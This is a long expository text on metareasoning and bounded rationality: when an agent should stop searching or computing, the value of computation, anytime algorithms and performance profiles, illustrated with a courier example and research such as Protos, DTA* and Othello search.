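Moore's ideal agent can mislead the builder of a program that has to stop searching early. Suppose the courier's memory implies that the bridge is closed, but the proof combines a river level, a tide table and a city regulation, and takes ten minutes to find. Moore's agent would believe that the bridge is closed. The courier searches for one second, finds no proof and records that it doesn't believe the bridge is closed. It then applies the premise "if I don't believe the bridge is closed, it is open" and concludes that the bridge is open. Its starting information may all have been correct, including the premise as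 applied to an ideal agent. The mistake was to treat an unfinished search as proof that the closure didn't follow from its memory.

Konolige's deduction model, which Moore summarises, describes a more realistic agent. The agent has some initial beliefs and a set of inference rules that may produce only some of the consequences of those beliefs. The model can therefore represent an agent that believes the tide table and the regulation but never combines them.

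David Israel, who worked with Moore and Konolige, weakened a different assumption, that the agent knows everything about its own beliefs. He required only that an agent that believes p does not also believe that it doesn't believe p. The courier may have no opinion about whether it believes that the bridge is closed, but if it does believe this, it won't deny it. Israel's agent still believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so his logic doesn't deal with the unfinished search.

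Another solution is to record when the agent lacked a belief. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a program that solves Moore's brother problem while keeping track of the time its own reasoning takes. At 14:31, the courier can check its current beliefs and record "at 14:31 I had not concluded that the bridge is closed". It doesn't need to search for every possible proof, and the record remains true even if it finds one at 14:40. The builder must still decide how long the courier should think before it treats the lack of a conclusion as evidence.

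### When the absence of a report proves little

Even an agent with unlimited time can go wrong if it assumes that its information is complete. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains the idea with a list of switches that mentions only those that are up. A program can infer that any other switch is down only if the list includes every switch that is up. EMYCIN's rule about bleeding factors depended on a similar assumption.

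Suppose the bridge is closed on 100 of every 1,000 trips and the city reports 90 of those closures. The courier then receives no report on 910 trips, and the bridge is closed on 10 of them, or about 1.1 per cent. If its radio link fails, it receives no report on any trip, and the bridge is closed on 10 per cent of them. With "if not Lp, then q" as a premise, the courier concludes in both cases that the bridge is open, with no sign of doubt. It is right that it doesn't believe the bridge is closed, but it errs in inferring from this that the bridge is open.

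Discovering the closure doesn't expose the false premise either. When the courier arrives and sees a barrier, it adds p to its beliefs. "If not Lp, then q" no longer applies, so nothing in its new beliefs contradicts the premise, and the courier will use the same reasoning at the next bridge. To learn from the mistake, it needs a record that it had no belief in a closure at 14:31, when the bridge was already closed. With enough such records, a builder could measure how often the courier's confident conclusions are right, much as testers measure the calibration of language models.

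The builder can also make the premise conditional on a working source of information. The premise then becomes that if the courier believes the city's reports are reaching it, and does not believe the bridge is closed, the bridge is open. When the link fails, the courier will believe neither that the bridge is open nor that it is closed, and another rule can send it to look. The courier should believe that the reports are arriving only if it has received a message recently. If it assumed the link was working because it had not been told of a fault, it could again wrongly conclude from a broken link that the bridge is open.

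## Deciding when to stop thinking

Before its search is finished, the courier must decide whether to keep computing or act on what it has found so far. A fixed limit, such as one second per decision, is too long when one route is obviously better and may be too short when two routes look almost equal. Rational metareasoning instead compares how much each further computation is likely to improve the decision with how much time it would take.

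The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits him with distinguishing two kinds of rationality in 1952. Type I follows decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, while type II takes them into account. In 1968 Good proposed using type II rationality to control a chess program's search. Twenty years later Eric Horvitz at Stanford, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, worked out versions that programs could run.

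### The value of a computation

Suppose the courier rates route A at 10 and route B at 8, where higher is better. It can run a traffic calculation that will change B's rating to 14 with probability 1/3 or to 5 with probability 2/3. Weighted by probability, these average 8, B's current rating. If the courier expected the calculation to raise B's rating on average, it should have raised the rating already.

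If B turns out to be worth 14, the courier switches to B and gains 4. If B is worth 5, it stays with A and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, before subtracting the value lost to the delay of calculating. If the delay loses 0.5, the calculation has a net value of about 0.83 and is worth running. If the delay loses 1.5, the net value is about −0.17, and the courier should set off along A.

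Suppose the courier rates route A at 10 and route B at 8. A calculation that would revise A's rating to 9 or 11 is worth nothing, because the courier would take A in either case. A calculation that would revise it to 5 or 15 with equal probability is worth something. If A falls to 5, the courier takes B instead and gains 3, because without the calculation it would have taken a route worth 5, even though it expected 10. If A rises to 15, the courier takes A as it would have anyway and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore 1.5.

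The value of a computation is thus the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of the computation:

```
value(S) = expected [ U(action chosen after S) - U(action chosen before S) ]
           - cost of the time S takes
```

Both utilities here are the ratings after S has run. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the control procedure that Russell and Wefald built on this formula:

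```
repeat:
    estimate the value of each available computation
    if none is above zero: take the action now rated best
    otherwise: run the computation with the highest value
```

The formula assumes that the time cost depends only on how long the computation takes. This fits what Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a fixed time cost, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting, but it fits a deadline less well. An extra second of planning hardly matters at 14:30, but it matters a great deal once the courier has only just enough time left to reach the pharmacy by 15:00.

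### Protos and the ventilator

Horvitz applied the idea to medicine. In one test problem, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and is not ventilated, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia.

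Here are some invented utilities for the four outcomes:

| | In respiratory failure | Not in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 60 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of failure, the ventilator is better when 80p + 60(1 − p) > 100(1 − p), or p > 1/3. The program only needs to determine whether p is above or below this threshold. The threshold also changes over time. If a delay reduces the value of ventilating a patient in failure from 80 to 60, the threshold rises to 0.4.

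Horvitz and colleagues calculated p from a network of 37 linked variables describing the physiology of intensive-care patients. Exact calculation in such networks can take a very long time, so they used a method that computes a lower and an upper bound on p and gradually narrows the gap between them. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds.

If the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9, the ventilator is the right choice wherever p lies between them, so more computation cannot improve the decision. If they are 0.2 and 0.6 and the program knows nothing else, it treats every value in between as equally likely, so its best estimate is 0.4 and it favours the ventilator. An instant and complete calculation might show that p is below 1/3, which would reverse the choice. With the utilities above, this possibility means that the calculation would raise expected utility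 by about 2.7. Horvitz and colleagues call this gain the expected value of perfect computation. A real calculation takes time and may stop short of the exact answer. If even a short delay lowers expected utility by more than 2.7, the program should make its recommendation immediately.

*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program that keeps estimating the value of further computation while it narrows the bounds. In one ventilator case, it stopped after 20 seconds, before the bounds showed for certain which option was better. When Horvitz made the same case less urgent, Protos continued for 42 seconds, long enough for the bounds to show this. The runs show that Protos adjusts its thinking time sensibly to the stated urgency, but they provide little evidence about how patients would fare, because the utilities were samples.

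### Why one-step estimates stop too early

To value a computation exactly, a program would have to consider everything it might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if the program would act immediately after it. They showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that this single-step assumption is untenable in general.

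*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a model of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The manager can run weather simulations first. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, so evacuating has the lower expected cost when the probability of serious damage is above 5 per cent. The manager initially puts that probability at 10 per cent for each city. One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers it to exactly 5 per cent, where the two choices have the same expected cost. A second lowers it to about 3.3 per cent, where not evacuating has the lower expected cost.

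The first simulation therefore can't improve the decision by itself, so a one-step estimate gives it a value of zero. Two simulations have an 85.5 per cent chance of both showing no serious damage, a result that would save 1/3, so the pair is worth about 0.29. A program that looks only one step ahead never runs the first simulation and so misses this gain.

Russell and Wefald also assumed that each computation changes the rating of only one action. A program can then compare the revised rating with the best of the others. The assumption fails if both of the courier's routes cross the same bridge, because a calculation about the bridge would change both ratings.

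Even when the assumption holds, a program can go wrong by considering one action at a time. Suppose A is rated 10 and B is rated 8, and a calculation about either action is equally likely to raise or lower its rating by 1.5. Neither calculation alone can change the courier's choice. If the courier runs both, there is a one in four chance that A falls to 8.5 and B rises to 9.5. B would then be better by 1, so running both calculations has an expected gain of 0.25.

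### Othello and route-finding

These simplifications still worked well in games. The usual method at the time, alpha-beta search, examines every line of play to a fixed depth, except those that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald wrote an Othello program that used the value of computation to choose which positions to examine. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same formula to evaluate positions, and it examined significantly fewer of them.

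That program always evaluated every reply to a position at once. Russell let it evaluate them one at a time in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). Suppose the opponent has ten possible replies and the program has evaluated six. The position is worth no more to the program than the worst of those six, but one of the remaining four could be worse. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being worse, the chance that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The program weighs this chance against the time needed to evaluate them. It also ignores any position whose value could not change the choice of move.

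Russell set the cost of time so that the new program would play at least as well as its opponent. Against alpha-beta search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and the new program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, it won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, about one for every sixty. With so few games, the saving in positions is better established than any difference in playing strength. The counts also leave out the time the program spent choosing what to examine, an omission that can make control rules look better than they are too.

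Russell and Wefald used similar reasoning for problems with no opponent, such as finding a route. Prasangsit (1999), in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, describes Russell and Wefald's algorithm DTA\*, which relies on estimates that are never too high and can only rise as the search goes deeper. Suppose the courier's best first turn leads to an estimated journey of 12 minutes and the next best to one of 14. Searching beyond the second turn is pointless, because its estimate can't fall. More search can change the choice only by showing that every continuation of the first turn takes more than 14 minutes. DTA\* therefore starts with the continuation least likely to exceed 14. If that continuation stays below 14, the first turn remains the best choice, and the program has confirmed this with little work. Russell and Wefald tested DTA\* on sliding-tile puzzles and robot path-planning.

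### Planning while the world changes

A drone has to fight gravity or drift while it plans. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents like this, whose situation can change while they think. At each step the agent either follows its current plan or spends the step improving it. The paper's method values another round of planning by assuming that the round will lower the estimated costs of the available actions by no more than the last one did. The method also assumes that the agent will stop planning after that round, but it repeats the estimate at every step.

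The experiments used a grid of 100 by 100 squares with strong winds. In one set of tests, the agent's initial plan had an average cost of 1,089, compared with 104 for the best possible plan. The method beat simpler policies, such as planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start, even when those policies used their best settings.

Lin and colleagues' method did badly on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from the goal whenever it stopped to plan. The agent often drifted into a square where it had no record of past planning, so it had to plan for another round to get one, and drifted again. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and never again was close to the best policy there. When Lin and colleagues added a wind that offered another way to the goal, their method recovered from such mistakes and did much better.

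Lin and colleagues found that looking more than one step ahead made performance worse, because each forecast relied on the previous one and the errors accumulated. Whether looking further ahead helps depends on how well a program can predict its own progress.

### A decision process about computations

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) modeled the choice of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard type of decision problem. Its states are the results obtained so far. In each state the program can run another computation, which reduces its total reward by c, or stop and receive the rating of the best action. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

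This formulation let them prove that a program relying on one-step estimates can stop too early but never too late, because whenever a one-step estimate favours another computation, so does the best policy. They also proved that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. If perfect information is worth 2 and c is 0.1, the best policy runs at most 20 computations on average.

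In a particular case, the program may run many more simulations. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with both possibilities equally likely. If the program simulates the second action and gets one success and one failure, the results cancel out and the two possibilities are equally likely again. If another simulation was worth running at the start, it still is. Because this can happen repeatedly, the program may use more computation than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any step.

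The same analysis exposed a flaw in programs that play Go by simulating many games from each possible move. UCT, a widely used method, chooses which move to simulate next by a rule designed for gamblers facing a row of slot machines. A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore runs too few simulations of moves that look poor, and it has no rule for stopping.

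Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one action at a time. In tests with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the alternatives, including the one-step policy. For Go, they used a cruder estimate of the value of each simulation. They applied it only to the choice of the next move and used UCT to direct the simulations beyond that. The program saved unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64 per cent of its games against plain UCT. Its advantage was smaller with very few or very many simulations. Part of the success came from tuning, since the experimenters first played calibration games to find a good value for c.

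### Learning what a computation is worth

Solving the decision process exactly takes too long for most problems, so Callaway and colleagues had a program learn an approximation. In many problems, the true value of a computation, before costs, is at least its value if the program acts immediately afterwards and at most the value of perfect information. Both of these bounds are easier to calculate than the true value. The program estimates the true value by taking a weighted average of the two bounds and the value of perfect information about only the matters the computation bears on, then subtracting a weighted cost. It finds good weights by trying different ones on thousands of practice problems.

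On problems with two to five actions, the learned policy scored 99.1 per cent of the best possible result, and a one-step policy scored about 91 per cent. The blinkered policy did very slightly better than the learned one, but it doesn't apply directly to planning, where one fact can affect many plans. On planning problems small enough for the experimenters to compute the best policy, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of that policy's score. On larger planning problems, it beat both the one-step policy and a version of the blinkered policy adapted to planning.

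These scores don't include the time spent choosing computations, but the tornado test does. The manager had 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, and the simulations lasted from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Callaway and colleagues deducted 3.6 seconds from the learned policy's time for each choice, and it still made better evacuation decisions than a policy that divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

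The hypothetical scenario suits the method because each simulation takes vastly longer than the choice. Further tests showed that the method loses its advantage when this is no longer true. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation changes the program's beliefs, which builders often lack.

### The regress

Choosing computations is itself a computation. If a program should reason about whether to run a traffic calculation, perhaps it should also reason about whether that reasoning is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the first step reduces the net gain. If the courier uses 0.2 to work out whether the calculation about route B is worth the 0.5 it takes, the net gain falls from 0.83 to 0.63. If working this out takes 1, the courier would have done better to set off along A without considering the calculation at all. The last such estimate, after which the courier stops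 calculating, also reduces the net gain.

Complexity theory strengthens the objection. In 2003, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that choosing computations optimally is hard even in simple settings. Dividing a fixed amount of time among algorithms working on different problems is NP-complete. Dividing computation among the actions a program has to choose from is NP-hard, even when each action is very simple to evaluate. Choosing a limited number of computations or observations to find out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard in general, which most researchers believe is harder still. No known method solves all cases of such problems in a reasonable time.

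Lin and colleagues proved that deciding optimally between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. Their proof constructs the decision problem by running the planner until it finishes and recording every state it passes through, so the program has already solved the planning problem before it decides whether to plan. Lin and colleagues therefore called optimal metareasoning impractical and turned to approximations.

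Horvitz replied that the regress matters mainly to someone who wants a provably optimal decision. A builder can use a quick formula at the meta level and stop there, as long as the improvement in decisions is worth the time it takes. The meta level can be simpler than the object level. In the ventilator problem, the object level works through a network of 37 variables, while the meta level needs only two bounds, some utilities and a forecast of how fast the bounds will narrow. Protos also had quick checks that let it skip even this and act immediately. Horvitz added that a program with no explicit control over its metareasoning still follows a policy about it, which the builder chose, knowingly or not.

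Another reply is to do the part that takes the most computation beforehand. Callaway and colleagues' program learned its weights before the tornado approached, so the training used none of the manager's 24 hours. This makes sense when the program will face many similar decisions, because the same training can be used for all of them.

These replies deal with the practical objection. The hardness results concern optimal choices in the worst case, so approximations may still do well on typical problems. But both replies leave open what a program should aim for if optimal metareasoning is infeasible.

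### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian answered this by changing what the builder optimises. Perfect rationality demands the best action at every moment, which no program can deliver in a complicated environment because computing takes time. Good's type II rationality, as they read it, demands the best sequence of computations for each decision, but finding that sequence may take longer than the decision allows. They proposed judging the program as a whole. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it will face:

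```
best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)
               among all programs that machine M can run
```

V is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in the environments E. It already includes the effect of every delay, whether the program spent the time on the object level, the meta level or a mixture, so we don't need to account for any further level. Some program can always meet the standard of maximizing V. For example, a computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions.

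Nobody knows which program is best for a complex machine, so Russell and Subramanian began with a simpler one, an automatic mail sorter. It has several procedures for reading an address, each with a known running time and average quality. It must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If the deadline is known in advance, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

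An uncertain deadline makes it worthwhile to run several procedures in order. Suppose the courier has a quick planner that takes 2 seconds and produces routes of quality 0.4, and a slow one that takes 5 seconds and produces routes of quality 0.7. A dispatcher will order the courier to leave at some moment in the next 10 seconds, all equally likely, and the courier will use the best route it has by then. The expected quality is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with the quick planner alone and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the slow one alone. If the courier runs the quick planner and then the slow one, it has the quick route from 2 to 7 seconds and the better route after that, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41.

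A courier built this way does no metareasoning on the road. Its builder could work out the order in advance only because the builder knew how long each planner would take and how good its routes would be.

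## Predicting one's own performance

A performance profile lists the answer quality to expect from an algorithm after each amount of running time. It gives a program the kind of knowledge that the courier's builder used to put the two planners in order. The program can look up what ten more seconds of planning will probably achieve before it spends them.

Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced profiles and a class of algorithms suited to them in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) point out in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* that Horvitz developed an essentially identical approach, which he called flexible computation.

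### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Dean and Boddy imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Somebody behind a partition that hides part of the belt puts objects on it at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it passes the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify it correctly, but the time it can give each object depends on how many arrive together.

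A procedure that needs four seconds to produce its only answer is useless if an object arrives in three, and it gains nothing from the extra time if the object arrives in ten. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that return some answer whenever the program stops them, return better answers when they run for longer, and can be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead. They called these anytime algorithms. Many existing methods qualified, including the successive approximations of numerical analysis and searches that look further ahead as time allows.

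Profiles let the robot divide its time among several objects. Suppose that after t seconds of analysis, the chance of classifying an object correctly is 1 − e^(−t/5). Object A reaches the end of the belt in 4 seconds and object B in 10. If the robot always works on the object that would benefit more from the next moment, it alternates between them until A is gone. A gets 2 seconds and B gets 8, so the robot can expect 0.33 + 0.80 = 1.13 correct classifications.

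Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure does better by working backwards from the last deadline. Only B is left between 4 and 10 seconds, so B gets those 6 seconds. The procedure then fills the first 4 seconds, giving each slice of time to the object whose profile is rising faster. B already has 6 seconds and A has none, so A gets all 4. The robot can now expect 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25 correct answers. With short enough slices, the procedure comes as close to the best schedule as the builder likes. It depends on diminishing returns and on the value of each answer being independent of the others. If the robot had to fit A onto B, for instance, one correct classification might be worthless without the other.

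### Building a profile

A builder usually makes a profile by experiment:

```
choose a measure of answer quality
for each of many sample problems:
    run the algorithm and note the quality at times t1, t2, ..., tn
for each of these times:
    store the average quality, or how often each level of quality occurred
```

One number may not be enough to measure quality. Horvitz and colleagues mention a partly sorted file, which can be out of order in several ways. Every record might be close to its final place, or the first half might be in order and the rest untouched. A builder can store a separate profile for each feature that matters.

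*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) reports that the algorithm often has to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks for complex problems.

In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean built profiles for their robot courier from randomly generated grids in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of being blocked. Without a planned path, the robot went round obstacles as it met them, and a trip took about three times as long as the distance alone would require. With a complete path, it took 1.07 times as long, which they rounded to 1. The expected saving grew in proportion to planning time until the path reached the destination, and more planning after that saved nothing.

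Suppose such a robot has two trips of 100 squares, covers a square per second, and needs half a second of planning per square. With no planning, the trips take 600 seconds. If the robot plans both paths before it leaves, it stands still for 100 seconds and travels for 200, a total of 300. If it plans only the first path before it leaves, which takes 50 seconds, and plans the second while it travels the first, the total is 250 seconds. Boddy and Dean's scheduler finds such arrangements by starting from the last trip and using the travel time before it for planning.

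Their robot could also spend time improving the order of its deliveries. The profile for this task predicted the total length of the improved tour but not the distances between stops. The scheduler therefore treated the distances as equal, although Boddy and Dean knew that a longer tour can sometimes take less time.

When one component supplies another, the profile should also depend on the quality of the input. Suppose the courier has to prepare a map before it plans a route. It can prepare a rough map in 5 seconds or a good one in 10. These invented figures show the route quality to expect:

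| Planning time | With a rough map | With a good map |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the courier has 15 seconds in total, it should spend 10 on the map and 5 on planning the route, for a quality of 0.60. A profile that averaged the two columns would predict 0.50 after 5 seconds of planning and 0.65 after 10. A courier using those averages would spend only 5 seconds on the map and 10 on planning, expecting a quality of 0.65 but getting 0.50.

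The age of the input can matter too. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that takes sensor readings once and then works out its response from them. Taking them early gives it longer to think, but the readings may be out of date when it acts. Dean and Boddy suggest a profile with two inputs, the time spent thinking and the time between the readings and the event.

### Choosing a stopping time

Suppose the courier's route planner reaches quality 1 − exp(−t/10) after t seconds, and each second of delay costs 0.02. The net value of planning for t seconds is:

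```
net value = 1 - exp(-t/10) - 0.02t
```

Planning is worthwhile as long as quality rises by more than 0.02 per second. The rate of improvement is exp(−t/10)/10, which falls to 0.02 when exp(−t/10) = 0.2. This happens at t = 10 × ln 5, or 16.1 seconds. The route then has quality 0.80, and the net value is 0.48.

The number 10 in the profile is the planner's time constant, and a larger one means a slower planner. If the builder measured it wrongly, the courier will still plan for 16.1 seconds:

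| True time constant | Quality at 16.1 s | Net value at 16.1 s | Best stopping time | Best net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.678 | 6.4 s | 0.831 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.478 | 16.1 s | 0.478 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.231 | 18.3 s | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.28 | −0.047 | 0 s | 0 |

If the true time constant is 20, the courier expects a quality of 0.80 but gets only 0.55. Its net value is still almost the best it could have achieved, because the best stopping time moves by only about two seconds. The slower planner improves less in the early seconds but has more left to gain later, and these effects nearly cancel out.

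Some errors of this kind would make the decision wrong. If the time constant is really 2, the courier wastes almost ten seconds refining a route that is already nearly perfect. If it is 50, even the first second of planning saves no more time than it takes, and the courier should leave immediately.

A good decision about when to stop is therefore weak evidence that a program has an accurate model of itself. The forecast's accuracy matters once anything else uses it. If the courier promises the dispatcher a route of quality 0.80, or passes 0.80 to another component as the quality of its input, the recipient gets a figure that is off by 0.25.

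### Interruptible and contract algorithms

The algorithms that Dean and Boddy described are interruptible, meaning they have an answer ready whenever the program stops them. A contract algorithm also gives better answers when it has more time, but the program has to set the time before the run starts. For example, a route planner might divide the town into the smallest squares that still let it finish in the time allowed. If the dispatcher orders the courier to leave before then, the planner may have no route at all.

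An interruptible algorithm can do a contract algorithm's job, because the program can simply stop it at the agreed time. To go the other way, a builder can run the contract algorithm repeatedly, double its time on each run, and keep the latest finished answer:

| Length of run | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at | 1 s | 3 s | 7 s | 15 s |

Suppose an interruption comes when the last finished run took L seconds. Each run was half as long as the next, so all the finished runs together took less than 2L seconds. The unfinished run would have taken 2L seconds. The interruption therefore came less than 4L seconds after the start, and the answer comes from a run that had more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a computer four times as fast, the converted algorithm would always do at least as well as the original algorithm that was given the deadline in advance, provided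 that at least one run had finished.

Doubling gives the best guarantee of any constant growth rate. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the factor is r²/(r − 1), which is 4 when r is 2 and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3.

The factor applies to time, and the loss of quality depends on the profile. Suppose the contract planner has the profile from the previous example and is interrupted at 14.9 seconds. A planner that had known this deadline would have reached a quality of 0.77, but the converted one has only the result of its 4-second run, with a quality of 0.33. A program that knows roughly when interruptions tend to come can choose better run lengths than plain doubling. Hansen and Zilberstein mention work by Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing on calculating the best sequence of runs when only the deadline's probabilities are known.

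### When to check progress

Hansen and Zilberstein call a stopping time chosen in advance a fixed allocation. It works well when the algorithm improves at a predictable rate and the urgency does not change. Otherwise a program can do better by monitoring, that is, checking the quality of its answer during the run and deciding each time whether to continue.

Monitoring needs a more detailed profile. Hansen and Zilberstein's version gives the probability of reaching each level of quality after a further period, given the quality the algorithm has reached so far. Before the run, the program can use this profile to fill in a table with a decision to stop or continue for every combination of time and quality. It starts from the last possible moment, when it must stop, and works backwards, comparing the value of stopping with the expected value of continuing. The number of basic operations grows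 with the number of time steps and with the square of the number of quality levels, so 100 steps and 20 levels take about 40,000. During the run, the program only has to look up its decision.

A program can skip the table and look just one step ahead if the algorithm has diminishing returns and each extra second of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that one-step monitoring is optimal under these conditions, as long as the monitoring itself takes negligible time. If the algorithm stalls before a large improvement, a program that looks only one step ahead stops too early.

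Checking may itself take time. Suppose the courier has a route of quality 0.4 and must leave within ten seconds, and each second of planning reduces the net value by 0.02. In each five-second period, the planner has an even chance of finding a route of quality 0.8, which it cannot improve further. Running for five seconds without a check gives an expected quality of 0.6, or a net value of 0.5 after subtracting 0.1 for the time used. Running for ten seconds gives an expected quality of 0.7 and, after subtracting 0.2, the same net value.

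If the program checks after five seconds, it can leave immediately when it has the better route, for a net value of 0.7. Otherwise it continues, for an expected net value of 0.4. The average is 0.55, so checking is worthwhile only if it reduces the value by less than 0.05. Hansen and Zilberstein's method makes this comparison for every possible interval. The resulting table shows how much longer to run the algorithm and whether to check after that time or stop without checking.

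### Predicting from the current run

Hansen and Zilberstein's table is the best possible one only if the profile describes the algorithm exactly. Svegliato and colleagues did away with the stored profile and predicted each run from its own early progress. Every tenth of a second, their program does the following:

```
add the quality of the current answer to the history of this run
fit a curve to the history and extend it to the latest allowed time
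if no future point on the curve is worth more than stopping now: stop
```

Most of their curves rise and then level off, as the quality of an anytime algorithm's results usually does. Fitting such a curve takes a few lines of code with a standard Python library.

They compared this method with Hansen and Zilberstein's monitors, which used stored profiles. One task was to shorten a tour of 50 to 90 cities, with 50 test problems of each size. On average, prediction from the current run lost 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of the best attainable value, and the stored profiles lost 1.8 to 3.7 per cent. The largest forecast error was under 21 per cent at the start of the run and under 7 per cent by the end.

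The program's performance depended more on how far ahead it looked than on where its predictions came from. When it considered only the next tenth of a second, it lost 14 to 37 per cent when predicting from the current run and 34 to 57 per cent when using stored profiles. Looking further ahead had made Lin and colleagues' planning agent perform worse, but a fitted curve gives all the future values at once, so errors don't build up from one forecast to the next.

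Prediction from the current run had a larger advantage in simulated robot path-planning, where the quality of a plan depended on how likely the robot was to avoid obstacles. On a map of a coal mine, it scored 87.9, compared with 56.0 for the stored profile. Svegliato and colleagues attribute this to large differences between individual problems, which a stored profile averages out. They also tested their method on a real robot in an office full of boxes. The robot took a risky path between the boxes when the penalty for delay was high, but planned for longer and went around them when it was low.

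Predicting from the current run still assumes a shape for the algorithm's progress curve. If an algorithm stalls for ten seconds and then suddenly improves, its early history gives no sign of the jump, while a profile of many complete runs could have recorded it. Prediction from the current run is probably better when problems vary a lot and progress is smooth.

### How a profile goes wrong

A stored profile is causally connected to its algorithm in only one direction. Editing the profile changes how long the program runs the algorithm, but changing the algorithm does not update the profile. A log that a program writes but never reads is connected only in the opposite direction. The history of the current run is connected in both directions, because the algorithm's progress determines the forecast and the forecast determines when the algorithm stops.

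Forecasts go wrong most often because the sample problems differ from the problems the program will meet. Boddy and Dean's profiles came from grids with 20 per cent of the squares blocked, so a robot that used them in a more crowded town would misjudge both the length of its trips and the benefit of planning. The builder can detect this mismatch by comparing forecasts with results over many runs, because the errors will fall mostly in one direction or grow with some feature of the problem, such as the number of blocked streets.

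The average error can be zero even when the profile is useless. Suppose the planner solves half of all problems perfectly within two seconds and makes no progress on the other half for a minute. The profile predicts a quality of 0.5 after two seconds, but each run's actual quality at that point is either 1 or 0. The builder therefore has to look at the spread of the errors as well as their average.

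Sometimes the program can't measure the quality of its answer while it runs. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of two delivery problems whose shortest tours have lengths of 100 and 250. A tour of length 250 is the best possible for the second problem but two and a half times the shortest length for the first, and the program doesn't know the shortest length until it has solved the problem. It can compare its answer with a lower bound instead. Svegliato and colleagues used the total length of the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which is quick to calculate and never longer than the shortest tour.

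A program can also predict the quality from things it can observe. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes trained a model to do this for planning under uncertainty, using the time spent so far, the planner's internal state and the difficulty of the problem as inputs.

An ordinary log doesn't show when a program has misjudged the quality of its current answer, because the log doesn't include the answer's true quality. The builder can find such errors by running the algorithm to completion on a sample of past problems and checking how good its earlier answers were. For problems that are too hard to finish, the builder has only bounds on the quality of those answers.

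A profile also goes out of date when the algorithm, the problem or the computer changes. Even if the code is unchanged, its profile becomes less accurate when other programs are using the processor or memory. In these cases the errors begin on a particular date, which a builder can identify if the program records each forecast and result along with its version and the machine it ran on. Testers collect similar records when they ask language models to predict their own success.

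An improvement to the algorithm can make the profile out of date without anybody noticing. Suppose an upgrade halves the route planner's time constant from 10 to 5 seconds, but the courier keeps its old profile. It still plans for 16.1 seconds and now finds routes of quality 0.96 instead of the expected 0.80. With a new profile, the courier would leave after 11.5 seconds, and its net value would rise from 0.64 to 0.67.

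## Letting a program change itself by trial

The courier's planner in that example got faster because somebody upgraded it. A program can also alter its own rules, try the new version and keep it if the results improve. Douglas Lenat worked on this for six years with a program called EURISKO and reported the results in *EURISKO* (1983).

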